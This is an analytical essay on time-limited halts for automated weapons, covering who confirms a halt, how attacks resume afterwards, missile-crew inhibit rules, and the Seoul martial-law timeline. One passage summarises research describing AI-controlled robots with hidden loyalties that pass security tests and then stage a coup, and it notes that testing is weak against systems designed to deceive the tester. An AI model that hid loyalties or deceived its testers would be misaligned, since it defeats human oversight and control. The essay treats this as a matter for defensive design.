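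*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the Senate investigation by Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that every command post had concluded within minutes on 3 June that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level conference partly to make sure everybody else knew. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A decision about a halt can also reach units late. The reviewer may need five minutes to decide and another ten to get the decision to every unit, so the window has to cover both.

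These times are probably close to the best an army could manage. The officers were awake and on duty, with open lines between them and separate sensors to compare, and they only had to determine whether missiles were coming. Finding out whether the enemy is using a hospital may require new pictures or a call to an intelligence officer who is off shift. An average of 10 minutes is plausible for a fully staffed headquarters but optimistic for a brigade commander woken by telephone.

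The same records show roughly how rare real alarms can be. Between January 1979 and June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 147 first-level conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, and four at the next level. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for the House of Representatives, reports a fifth conference at that higher level. None of the alarms was caused by an attack. If military halts were warranted only one time in a hundred, H would have to be about 9,900 to justify the 36-minute window. A legal adviser comparing a list with a map should be right much more often than a sensor that reacts to any flash of heat, but nobody has measured how much more often.

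Strategic Air Command reacted to these weak signals because it could have lost its bombers by waiting, while starting the engines was easy to undo. After June, it told its duty officer to first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds under most conditions. A halt rule could similarly require the caller to make one quick check against a second source whenever there is time. In the model, this raises w, and a small increase helps a lot when w is low.

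### When there are only seconds

Sometimes the deadline depends on how soon an incoming weapon will arrive. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers on these alarms, gives the warning times of the period as 25 to 30 minutes from satellites, about 15 from the northern radars, and three to seven for missiles fired from submarines near the coast. Defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles allows even less time. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, when a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet in the Iraq war, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

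No senior officer can review anything in ten seconds. In the model's main example, the window falls to zero once the loss assigned to an idle minute rises from 1 to 8, and a minute without air defence under attack surely does more harm than that. The exemption for defensive fire therefore follows from the same calculation that gives planned strikes a window of half an hour or more.

A second Patriot accident shows that ending a pause can be dangerous. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that nothing would fire without a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered them back to ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. The model leaves out this danger, which exists even if the pause was a mistake. For weapons that behave this way, it should include the risk of harm from each lapse.

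In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive it if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a technical report on telling friend from foe in combat.

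The five-second figure is hard to reconcile with the group's argument that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot really process and override a recommendation. The group does call five seconds a bare minimum, and says that time alone is not enough without training and a good display.

A minimum delay before each attack could not replace a halt. Five seconds might be long enough for an operator to notice children beside a truck, but not for the captain to find out whether a building listed as a hospital is still one. The delay would still help her by slowing each attack enough for somebody to call a halt.

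### How a known pause changes behaviour

Another assumption in the model is that people act the same whether or not they expect a pause. Stock markets give reason to doubt it. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by more than 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7.

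The index hit both limits on the first day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that it fell to the second limit seven minutes after the 15-minute pause ended. A broker told Bloomberg that investors had rushed to sell during the first stage because they feared a further fall. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, and the trading day lasted 14 minutes, or 29 including the pause, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

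An investor who may be unable to sell for the rest of the day has a reason to sell now, and the selling pushes the price towards the level at which a circuit breaker stops trading. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled the same market with and without a breaker. They found that with a breaker, prices swing much more violently as they approach the trigger, which makes the market more likely to reach it. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also reported that a breaker makes reaching the trigger more likely. Their data supported the model's predictions. The published version also found that breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall.

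The Chinese episode is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only two days, when investors were already nervous. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) notes that a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the regulator said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. But Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded that the halts failed to steady the market and made it more volatile.

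Part of the trouble may have been where the two limits were set. Analysts told Fortune that they were too low and too close together. American exchanges use limits of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, according to Monash Lens.

A military halt has no public price that shows how close it is, and soldiers cannot leave a war because they dislike the rules, but the comparison with markets holds better inside the headquarters. If the staff hear that the captain is asking about the target list, a commander who expects a halt to last all night could bring the attacks forward. The drones would then reach the hospital sooner than if the captain had kept quiet, which would be a military form of the magnet effect. A short window reduces the temptation, because the commander stands to lose 40 minutes instead of six hours. The rule could also forbid anyone to bring forward an attack on a target once somebody has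 formally questioned that target.

The minutes after a lapse need similar care. In China, traders sold after the short pause because a much longer one might follow. A commander whose force has just resumed may likewise fear that a late confirmation will halt it again, and launch everything at once. The units should therefore return to the original schedule, with the delayed attacks spread out.

### What an enemy could do with a known window

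Traders also exploit published limits. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes large Chinese investors who together push a share up to its daily price limit and sell at a profit the next day. An enemy has stronger motives to exploit a published limit on a military halt, and more ways to do it.

Suppose the enemy needs half an hour to move a rocket battery and knows that a halt lasts at most 36 minutes. On the figures in the main example, a mistaken halt would usually not give the enemy enough time, because the reviewer ends about three-quarters of them within half an hour. But if the enemy can jam the link between the caller and the reviewer, no answer gets through, the halt runs its full length, and the battery moves safely every time.

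An enemy who would welcome pictures of a bombed hospital could also use the same jamming to block the answer to the captain's halt, so that the halt lapses and the attacks resume. In the model, silence is a sign that the officer is asleep or out of reach. Silence is weaker evidence of that when the enemy can cause it, and it may itself be a warning. If contact with headquarters is suddenly lost, the reviewer's deputy should try another channel.

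One countermeasure is to have a computer pick the window's length at random for each halt. If the length varies between 20 and 50 minutes, the expected loss in the model rises by only about 2 per cent, and the enemy who has jammed the link and needs 30 minutes succeeds two times in three instead of every time. This gain is modest, and varying the window adds confusion because the caller, the reviewer and the operators must all know the deadline chosen for each halt. An enemy who has got into their network will know it too. Randomness is worth adding if the software makes it easy, but it cannot replace a second radio link.

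Windows that vary with the threat are more useful, provided somebody sets them in advance. In the main example, the loss from each idle minute is 1 and the best window is 36 minutes. For a mobile target that may soon disappear, the loss might be 3, which gives a window of 22 minutes. For defensive fire, the loss is 8 or more and the window is zero. For a planned strike near a hospital, with H at 9,000, the window is the full hour. The staff could mark each target's class while drawing up the target list, long before anyone has a reason to argue about a particular halt.

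Letting the window change during the halt is riskier. If it shortens whenever sensors report a higher threat, the enemy can end a halt by firing a few cheap rockets. If the commander declares the threat level, he can end a halt himself by declaring a higher one. Research on markets offers some support for using conditions that are hard to bring about deliberately. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt tied to how violently prices are moving has milder side effects than one tied to a particular price. But this finding concerns what starts a halt, so it offers little guidance on how long a military halt should last.

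The model also helps decide when the clock should start, because the reviewer's silence can't be taken as a response until the request has arrived. If a bad link delays the request by 15 minutes, a 36-minute window counted from the call leaves the reviewer only 21. It is better to start the clock when the reviewer's headquarters acknowledges the request, with an outer limit in case no acknowledgement comes. For the captain's planned strikes, the window could last 60 minutes from the acknowledgement but end no later than 90 minutes after the drones begin to circle, so the request could arrive half an hour late without forcing a recall.

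## Who confirms a halt, and what if they gave the order

A 60-minute halt does little for the captain if the brigade commander who answers her call is the one who approved the hospital as a target. He is also the senior officer she can reach most easily. A good confirming authority would answer quickly, understand the operation, have no stake in the disputed order and keep working under enemy attack, but few people or bodies can do all of that.

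### Four candidates

The simplest choice is the next commander up, which should mean the one above whoever approved the disputed order. The captain's request would then go to the division commander, who leads several brigades. His headquarters is staffed all night, he knows why the targets matter, and if he is killed his deputy takes over. But he may have set the objective that the attack serves, and he probably trusts a colonel he chose more than a captain he has never met. His objective and his loyalty to the colonel matter a great deal if he wanted the hospital hit, but hardly at all if it is on the list by mistake, because then he doesn't want to bomb it either.

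A senior officer outside the operation, such as the duty general at another headquarters, has no stake in tonight's attack. But he knows nothing about it, and briefing him might take ten or fifteen minutes of the window. If the brigade staff brief him, he hears the commander's version first. The captain's message should therefore go to him directly, with her reason and the two disputed entries. He is more likely to survive a strike on the division because he is farther away, but the enemy has more places to cut a long link.

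A standing panel might consist of five officers, including a lawyer and an intelligence officer, any three of whom can decide. If all five are reachable and each answers independently after 10 minutes on average, the third answer arrives after 7.8 minutes on average, compared with 10 minutes for one named officer. A panel takes longer overall because its members discuss the decision. They bring more kinds of knowledge than one officer would, but they may defer to the most senior among them, and they may all work for the general who wants the attack.

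The last option is a civilian official or a legislature. A defence official on call can answer as fast as a general and has no military career to protect, but he serves the government that may have ordered the attack. A legislature can be more independent, at least when the government's opponents control it, but it is far too slow to settle two entries on a target list before the drones run low on fuel, and most of its members could not lawfully see the intelligence. It is a realistic option only when the force is operating at home.

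### How often somebody answers

If each person can be reached in time with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a single named officer can be reached 80 per cent of the time. At least one of three named deputies can be reached with probability 1−0.2³, or 99 per cent. At least three members of a panel of five can be reached with probability 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵, or 94 per cent.

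People who answer can still be wrong, so the table adds a 10 per cent chance that each person misjudges a halt. It assumes that the first deputy to answer decides alone and that the panel needs three votes to confirm.

| Confirming authority | Enough people answer in time | A warranted halt gets confirmed | An unwarranted halt gets confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 80% | 72% | 8% |
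| Three of a panel of five | 94% | 86% | 0.5% |
| First of three deputies to answer | 99% | 89% | 10% |

The deputies confirm slightly more of the warranted halts, but the panel almost never confirms an unwarranted one. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrongly prolonged halt would do. The deputies are probably good enough when the halt would continue for another hour, but the panel's extra votes are worth having when it would ground the force until further notice. As with callers, the figures overstate the panel's reliability if its members all look at the same faulty display.

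Having three deputies also lets a commander who wants to resume phone the one most likely to agree with him, if the first answer settles the matter. The system should send the request to all three at once. If two of them give opposite answers, the halt should stand until the window closes or a more senior officer decides.

Even so, appointing several deputies is an easy improvement. In the earlier model of the window, raising the share of answered calls from 80 to 99 per cent cuts the expected loss per halt from 33 to about 10.

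### What an attack does to the arithmetic

These figures rest on the assumption that each officer's absence is independent of the others'. That is reasonable when the reasons are sleep, meals and flat batteries, but not when an enemy jams the radio relay they all depend on.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single failure cuts off everybody at once, while each officer's overall chance of being reached stays at 80 per cent. The panel's figure drops from 94 to 89 per cent and the deputies' from 99 to 90. Adding more deputies doesn't help, because even a hundred could not answer more than 90 per cent of the time. If the enemy deliberately cuts the link at the moment of the halt, no arrangement that relies on it works.

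Shared failures also happen without enemy action. Cronk (2010) reported in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* that a fault interrupted communication between a control centre in Wyoming and 50 nuclear missiles for nearly 45 minutes. A 36-minute window could have started and ended during that outage.

A second network that fails independently, also 10 per cent of the time, raises the ceiling from 90 to 99 per cent. For this to work, the force must accept a properly authenticated confirmation whichever route it arrives by. Missile crews have long treated their own orders this way. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, based largely on information from the retired Air Force sergeant Mitch Cannon, records an old maxim that if the cook brings an emergency message with your lunch and it authenticates, you act on it.

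The rule can also pass the decision to another headquarters when nobody answers. American crews have to give their missiles what amounts to a stand-down order every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. If a crew does not respond to the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles start checking for commands from an aircraft that serves as a backup control post. The missed response does not itself launch them. A halt request could likewise move to an alternate headquarters after ten minutes without an answer, which would leave time for several attempts within the captain's 60-minute window. The alternates must be as trustworthy as the original, because an enemy or a scheming commander could block one headquarters to reach another.

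### Missile crews who overrule each other

The authority that confirms a halt need not be senior to whoever called it. In the American Minuteman force, crews of equal standing can stop and overrule one another. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground control centres, each with two officers on duty. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's article for the missile wing in Wyoming. The second vote can also come from an airborne command centre, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. A single control centre can send an inhibit command to block a launch, but several centres together can override that command if the launch is authorised.

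The equipment made stopping easier than launching. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018) describes a control centre of about 1968. The launch switch needed a key from a box that neither officer could open alone. Safety rules required that the crew be able to reach the inhibit switch instantly, so the plastic cover over the controls normally stayed open.

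Under current U.S. rules, missile crews check one another. The Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require at least two control centres to monitor each missile and be able to inhibit its launch, except during certain tests and emergency operations. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin inhibiting at once. If a missile can't respond to an inhibit command and has not already blocked its own launch, someone must lock it in a safe position by hand.

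Except at raised alert, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required the crew to clear its launch codes and keep only the inhibit code when just one centre remained in control. A crew with nobody to check it could therefore stop a launch but not start one. An automated force could apply the same principle by letting a headquarters that has lost contact with every outside reviewer keep its power to halt but not add new targets.

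Missile crews test the inhibit function every day with the real code, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*. The test matters because a missile can fail to process the command for many reasons, most often because its guidance set is not working. A halt function for drones needs the same routine testing, since a force that has never practised halting may fail to do so when ordered.

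The rules also require a "one-vote timer" to run for at least 30 minutes when a missile receives a launch command from only one crew, so that other crews have time to notice the command and inhibit it. The 1996 edition set the same minimum for some missile systems and six hours for another. This purpose suggests that a lone vote could take effect when the time runs out, but the timer rule does not specify this, and an officer quoted by Wiese insists that one crew cannot launch by itself.

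Here the delay applies to the attack, and the objectors do not have to meet a deadline to keep their objection in force. An automated force could also adopt this rule, attacking at once if two people in different places had approved the target but waiting half an hour for objections if only one had. If only the brigade commander had approved the hospital as a target, the captain might have had the time she needed without calling a halt.

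Two people sitting side by side do not really judge independently. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a safety study of the Minuteman, recommended a simple barrier so that the two launch officers could not see each other during a launch. It also proposed investigating how much safety extra people, possibly at other locations, would add. For the same reason, members of a confirming panel should vote separately before they talk.

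Applied to halts, the peer system would let the captain's halt stand unless, say, two other authorised callers voted against it. No one would have to wake a general, and colleagues in scattered posts are hard to disable at the same time. With twenty callers, however, a commander could probably find two who would side with him, so a computer should choose the voters at random.

The comparison also has a serious limit. Missile crews answer a narrow question, whether a valid order has arrived, and each crew can check the order against its own authentication documents. Deciding whether the enemy is using a hospital takes judgement and intelligence that the captain's colleagues may lack. And the override exists to make sure an authorised launch goes ahead. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that most experts believe only the president can order a launch and no one can veto it, and that the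 command system was built to enable a quick launch, not to block one. The crews can stop a rogue colleague, but they have no way under this arrangement to overrule a president who issues a valid but reckless order.

### When the confirming authority gave the order

Now suppose the division commander put the hospital on the list himself, knowing it was full of patients. The captain halts the attack, and her request for confirmation goes to him. He can refuse it or ignore it until the window closes, and neither choice has any consequence for him that night. If the rule lets him end halts early, he can resume the attack within a minute, and the captain will have barely delayed it.

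The obvious fix is to bar anyone who gave or approved the disputed order from refusing confirmation or ending the halt. The request then goes to the next level. The system can identify most of these people from the signatures on the target list, but a commander may prefer to give an unlawful order orally, so the captain should also be able to name him. To keep callers from using this to exclude any general they dislike, naming someone could move the request up one level without lengthening the window.

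If a president or defence minister gave the order, no higher authority exists to confirm the halt, and every officer who might confirm it is subordinate to the person who wants it to end. An officer may still do so, at great personal risk. If nobody does, the halt lapses when its time runs out, and the value of the delay depends on what somebody outside the chain of command can do in that time.

### Six hours in Seoul

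South Korea recently showed how fast an outside body can act. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in an unannounced television address. *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024), a Korea Herald timeline, puts the declaration at 10:23 p.m. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* puts it at 10:27, *A timeline of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024) begins at 10:29, and CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* gives 10:30.

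South Korea's constitution requires a president to notify the National Assembly of martial law and to lift it if a majority of members ask, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The martial law decree, quoted by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, prohibited the Assembly's activities, so one of the operation's first targets was the body entitled to stop it.

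Soldiers tried to enter the Assembly's compound while citizens gathered to protest. According to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*, some troops broke windows to get into the building but never reached the main chamber. The Speaker arrived at about 12:35 a.m. and opened the session at 12:47. The 190 members who voted, 18 of them from the president's party, unanimously chose to lift martial law at around 1 a.m. Troops and police began to leave soon afterwards, and martial law formally ended at 4:30 a.m. after a cabinet meeting.

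The Assembly therefore needed about two and a half hours to vote, and the government took another three and a half to end martial law formally. A 60-minute halt called at 10:30 p.m. would have lapsed at 11:30, more than an hour before the Speaker reached the chamber. A three-hour halt would have lasted until 1:30 a.m., half an hour after the vote, and a six-hour halt until 4:30, just as martial law ended. Time limits designed for a suspect target list are much too short for this kind of emergency.

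The delay mattered so much in Seoul because the Assembly could use it. Members learned of the emergency at once because the president announced it on television. They had a clear legal power to end it and were able to enter their chamber. The opposition also held a majority, and the 172 votes from outside the president's party would have been enough in an Assembly of 300. In a country where the president's party controls the legislature, or where members are far from the capital, the same delay of two and a half hours might have achieved nothing.

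The episode also does not show that the usual kind of halt would have helped, because a soldier who breaks a window or blocks a door has not started an engagement. A halt meant to protect a legislature must also stop the force from moving towards the building, surrounding it or detaining people. It would need to exempt medical evacuation and withdrawal, or it could leave armed machines in the corridors.

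The soldiers in Seoul were also people, and they did not reach the chamber in time to stop the members. An automated force might have reached it sooner, because drones would not have recognised a neighbour in the crowd and nobody could have talked them into waiting.

A court would have been too slow to confirm a halt on the night Yoon declared martial law. The Constitutional Court did not rule until four months later, when it removed him from office. It held that it could review the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. It also ruled by eight votes to none that the declaration and related acts broke the constitution, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

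### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains why automation could make such an attempt easier. A leader who wants to seize power has traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but he would no longer need it if AI systems loyal only to him replaced them. The report also describes a scenario in which military robots, secretly built to be loyal to their makers, pass security tests and then carry out a coup.

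One of its remedies is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This spreads control over how the force is built, so a hidden loyalty in one provider's AI need not affect every unit. But it doesn't settle who may stop the force once it is in use. A president who commands drones from five suppliers still controls all of them if they work as designed. A halt with an outside confirming authority deals with that problem by giving a few officials some of the power that thousands of soldiers have when they can refuse orders.

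Secret loyalties in a drone's software would defeat the halt itself. The drone could pass the inhibit test every morning and still ignore the real command during a coup. Daily testing is good at finding broken equipment but weak against equipment designed to deceive the tester. One partial defence is to put the halt in a separate circuit that physically blocks weapon release, and to buy that circuit from a different supplier than the one that wrote the drone's software.

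Giving more people the power to call a halt creates a risk that plotters will use it. Suppose a group of officers plotting a coup has ground troops on its side, and automated units are guarding the parliament. One conspirator authorized to call a halt could stop those units for three hours while the troops drive in. The legislature must therefore be able to end a domestic halt as well as confirm it, but that helps only if enough members, or a small committee acting for them, can be reached before the troops arrive.

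### Remedies and the unity of command

Automatic notice is the easiest remedy. The system would send a copy of the halt message to people outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, and the commander could not prevent it. In Seoul, the president's own broadcast alerted legislators. A leader who used an automated force quietly would make no such broadcast, and legislators might not learn of the operation until the drones were outside the legislature.

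Too many notices would be useless, however, because the committee would soon stop reading them. With twenty callers per brigade and the false-halt rate assumed earlier, fifty brigades would send about 360 false alarms a year, or one a day. It would be better to log routine halts and alert the outside body only when someone involved in the disputed order refuses or ignores the request, or when the force is operating at home. Sending notices also exposes secrets to more people, although a message that a halt has occurred need not include the target list.

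Notice only helps if the recipient can act, so a more ambitious remedy is to have an authority outside the chain of command confirm the halt. The main objection is that this weakens unity of command, the principle that one commander directs a force and answers for the result. A commander who has planned an attack with artillery, aircraft and drones can't easily carry it out if a committee elsewhere may keep the drones grounded. If the attack fails, he and the committee can blame each other. Soldiers may hesitate over whose order to follow, and the enemy has another group of people to deceive.

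A partial solution is to let the outside committee decide only whether an existing halt continues. It could not choose targets, move units or start a halt, and the commander could still use every weapon the halt did not cover. Responsibility would stay fairly clear, because the record would show who kept the drones grounded and for how long. A wrong decision by the committee could still harm the military effort.

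The objection mostly succeeds for operations abroad. A general who outranks the officer behind the disputed order is faster and better informed than any civilian body, and the usual reason for a halt is a mistake that he also wants to correct. The captain's request should go to the division commander and two deputies, bypassing anyone who approved the list. If a disqualified officer tries to interfere, an outside inspector should be notified. An outside authority would add protection only against a crime ordered from high up, and during a battle it would probably be too slow to help much.

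The objection is much weaker at home, because a president needs unity of command to turn the force on the legislature. Waiting also usually does less harm, because police and human soldiers can still deal with a gunman or a riot while the automated force is halted, and air defences can keep their exemption. Based on the Korean figures, the window could run for at least three hours, and longer if the legislature is in recess. The rule should define "at home" by where the targets are, because otherwise a government that wanted the shorter window could describe an operation in its own capital as national defence.

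## What happens when the window closes

Suppose the captain calls her halt at 2:10 a.m. Division headquarters acknowledges it at once, which starts the 60-minute window, but nobody there makes a decision. At 3:10 the halt lapses, which ends the order to stop but does not settle whether the drones should start attacking again.

With human soldiers, there is rarely a need to distinguish between lifting a ban on attacks and ordering them. When a cease-fire order ends, a gunner is allowed to fire, but he still has to look at the target and decide to shoot, and he might notice that a bus has parked in front of it. An automated force with a loaded target list doesn't pause like this unless its designers add that step. Without it, lifting the ban has the same effect as ordering the attacks.

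The list also goes out of date during a halt. Suppose it has 40 entries: the hospital, the waterworks, 28 other fixed sites, and ten vehicles and rocket launchers that move around. If a mobile target stays in one place for four hours on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment, 22 per cent of those in place at 2:10, or about two of the ten, will have left by 3:10. After a six-hour halt, 78 per cent would have left. Fixed sites change too. Suppose one is a truck park, where several families fleeing the fighting stop for the night at three o'clock. The halt has put them in danger, because if the captain had done nothing, the drones would have struck the truck park at about 2:45, before they arrived.

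### Three ways to restart

Under automatic resumption, the drones leave their holding pattern at 3:10 and attack 38 entries. The two disputed ones stay off limits until somebody has checked them. The halt cannot outlast its window even if the enemy has destroyed the headquarters, and a mistaken caller delays the force by an hour at most. But nobody has looked at the list since the evening, and the drones strike the truck park with the families in it. The Patriot launcher had the same fault. When an officer ordered it back to ready, it fired on a friendly aircraft without anyone deciding to attack.

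A second rule requires a new order from the operational commander, here the brigade commander, before the attacks resume. The halt lapses at 3:10, but the drones keep circling until he gives that order. This differs from a halt with no time limit because the lapse changes who can restart the attacks. Before 3:10, only the division commander or his deputies can do so, because the brigade commander approved the disputed targets. After that, the brigade commander can restart the other 38 attacks on his own signature. His staff have a reason to look at new pictures before he signs, because if he signs without looking, there will be a record that he did so after an officer had warned him about his list.

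This rule fails when the staff cannot reach the officer who must sign. Drones that began circling at 2:10 must turn for home at 3:40. Suppose the staff can reach him 90 per cent of the time and he then answers after 10 minutes on average. He would answer within the half-hour 86 per cent of the time, so about one lapse in seven would send the drones home. On the earlier figures, one halt in five lapses when the window is 60 minutes, so the drones would go home after about 3 per cent of halts. A deputy who can sign for him would lower that figure, but jamming would raise it, since jamming that cuts off the division may also cut him off.

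Stepwise resumption restores the drones' powers one at a time. The drones first take new pictures of the targets. They then attack the fixed sites that still look as they did when the commander approved them, but they don't attack mobile targets until an operator has identified them again. In the example, 27 fixed sites pass this check within minutes, and the truck park fails because people have appeared in it.

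The picture check only detects whether a target has changed since the commander approved it, so it cannot catch a target that was wrongly approved in the first place. A hospital full of patients at dusk would pass because it looks the same at three in the morning. Only a person who has looked into the captain's concern should release the hospital and the waterworks.

| Rule | What the drones do at 3:10 | The truck park | If nobody can reach the commander |
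|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic resumption | Attack 38 entries | They strike it with the families inside | They attack anyway |
| Fresh order | Keep circling | Safe if his staff check new pictures | They fly home at 3:40 |
| Stepwise resumption | Attack the 27 fixed sites that look unchanged | They hold fire | They attack those 27 sites only |

For planned strikes, the best arrangement is probably a fresh order that releases targets in steps. The commander is then responsible for the restart, and the picture check catches what his staff miss. Automatic resumption suits very short pauses, such as the five minutes operators take to challenge the sender of a suspicious halt message. Only about 2 per cent of the mobile targets would leave in that time, and an enemy should not be able to make a commander reissue his orders by sending one forged message.

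A fresh order adds little when a president is using the force against his own legislature, because he will gladly sign it.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued against quick restarts in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He discusses a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. When its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, the software rightly narrows what the weapon may do. If one reading then improves for a few seconds, software that simply reverses the restriction can immediately restore full permission to attack.

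Oktenli argues that a weapon's permission to fire should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Otherwise, an enemy who learns the threshold could switch a jammer on and off to control when the weapon may fire. Even without an enemy, readings that hover around a threshold can make the weapon switch repeatedly between engaging and not engaging, which he calls permission flapping. Engineers prevent similar problems with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, a thermostat can start the heating at 18 degrees and stop it at 20, so that small temperature changes don't keep switching it on and off.

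As an invented example, suppose a weapon tests its link once a second, and each test succeeds independently with probability p. The average wait for k successes in a row is (p^(−k) − 1)/(1−p) seconds. A healthy link (p = 0.99) passes ten tests in a row after about 11 seconds on average. A half-jammed link (p = 0.5) takes 34 minutes on average, compared with two seconds if a single success is enough. An enemy could still deliberately stop jamming for ten seconds, so requiring persistence is not a complete defence. Oktenli also suggests independent corroboration or new input from the operator.

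He would write the requirement in four parts. Designers first list what must be true before the weapon may navigate, track a target or attack it. If a mandatory condition fails, the weapon loses the permission immediately and regains it only on lasting evidence that the condition is met again. The restored permission depends on that evidence, so it ends if the target track, the navigation fix or the software version changes before the weapon fires. Finally, testers attack the recovery step, for example with pulsed jamming. He leaves the numbers to be set for each mission, because a short-range defence facing a massed attack needs a different recovery rule from a weapon flying near civilians. The article argues for this approach but reports no test results.

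Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy would jam continuously and create a sanctuary where no weapon may fire. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and links, and that a weapon with full permission and bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He argues that designers should instead plan what the weapon may still do while the evidence is poor. It could keep navigating, watching, relaying data or returning to a set area. It could also attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would need outside confirmation to attack other kinds.

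This works well against an enemy who switches a jammer on and off, because a brief break in the jamming no longer restores anything. It only partly works against an enemy who can jam continuously, since targets that need outside confirmation stay safe for as long as the jamming lasts. The case for accepting that drawback is strongest near civilians.

Unlike in Oktenli's example, nothing has recovered when a halt lapses. The captain has as much reason to doubt the hospital entry at 3:10 as she had at 2:10, so Oktenli's principle of tying permission to evidence supports keeping the disputed targets off limits after the lapse. The principle also makes sense for the rest of the list. The commander approved the truck park because pictures showed trucks there, so his approval should not stand once the families arrive.

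The requirement for new evidence cannot apply to the whole force, though. Instruments can show that a link works again, but a person has to establish whether the enemy is using a hospital, and that person may never turn up. A caller, unlike a jammed sensor, may also be lying, which is one reason for having a time limit. The drones should attack disputed or altered targets only when new evidence supports it, but the commander should regain use of the rest of the force when the time limit expires.

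### A bill that would require an evaluation first

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI in decisions about force. Like Directive 3000.09, it would hold each weapon to set limits. A weapon that could not complete an engagement within those limits would have to terminate it. Preparations for the engagement could not restart until an operator and a commander had assessed the deficiencies and recommended changes.

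The directive is looser than the bill because it lets a weapon continue once its operator gives it more input. The bill would involve a commander and require a diagnosis. The bill sets no deadline for the evaluation, so the engagement would stay stopped if the officers did nothing.

The bill would help the captain no more than the directive does, because her drones are within their limits. Its clause on lost communications would bar an unmanned weapon that has lost contact from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. But if the commander's approval of the list counts as selection, a drone that had lost its link could still attack the hospital.

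The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US SB4697* (2026) showed a single sponsor in June, and PolicySoup's *S. 4697 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) still listed it with the Senate Armed Services Committee on 24 July. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it. A rival approach had got further by the summer. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the same committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write Directive 3000.09 into law, including its looser rule on continuing.

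### A deadline that should stop a war

Inaction by Congress also has a legal effect under the War Powers Resolution, an American law of 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without the approval of Congress must report it within 48 hours. Under the official text published by govinfo, the president must stop using the forces within 60 calendar days of when the report was made or due, whichever came first, unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorised the operation. govinfo's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3*, a record of practice in the House of Representatives, lists two more exceptions, which apply if Congress extends the period by law or is physically unable to meet. The president can also seek up to 30 extra days if the troops need them to withdraw safely, as Bangor Daily News (2026) explained when the deadline for the Iran war arrived.

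On paper, Congress can therefore end a war by doing nothing, because the 60-day limit needs no vote. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) explains that this matters because a vote to end a war now has to survive the president's veto, which takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The law also let both chambers order a withdrawal without his signature, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision most lawyers have regarded that part as unconstitutional.

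Much depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that reported the bill wrote that the word covered even a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet, if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser defined it much more narrowly, requiring that American units be actively exchanging fire with the enemy.

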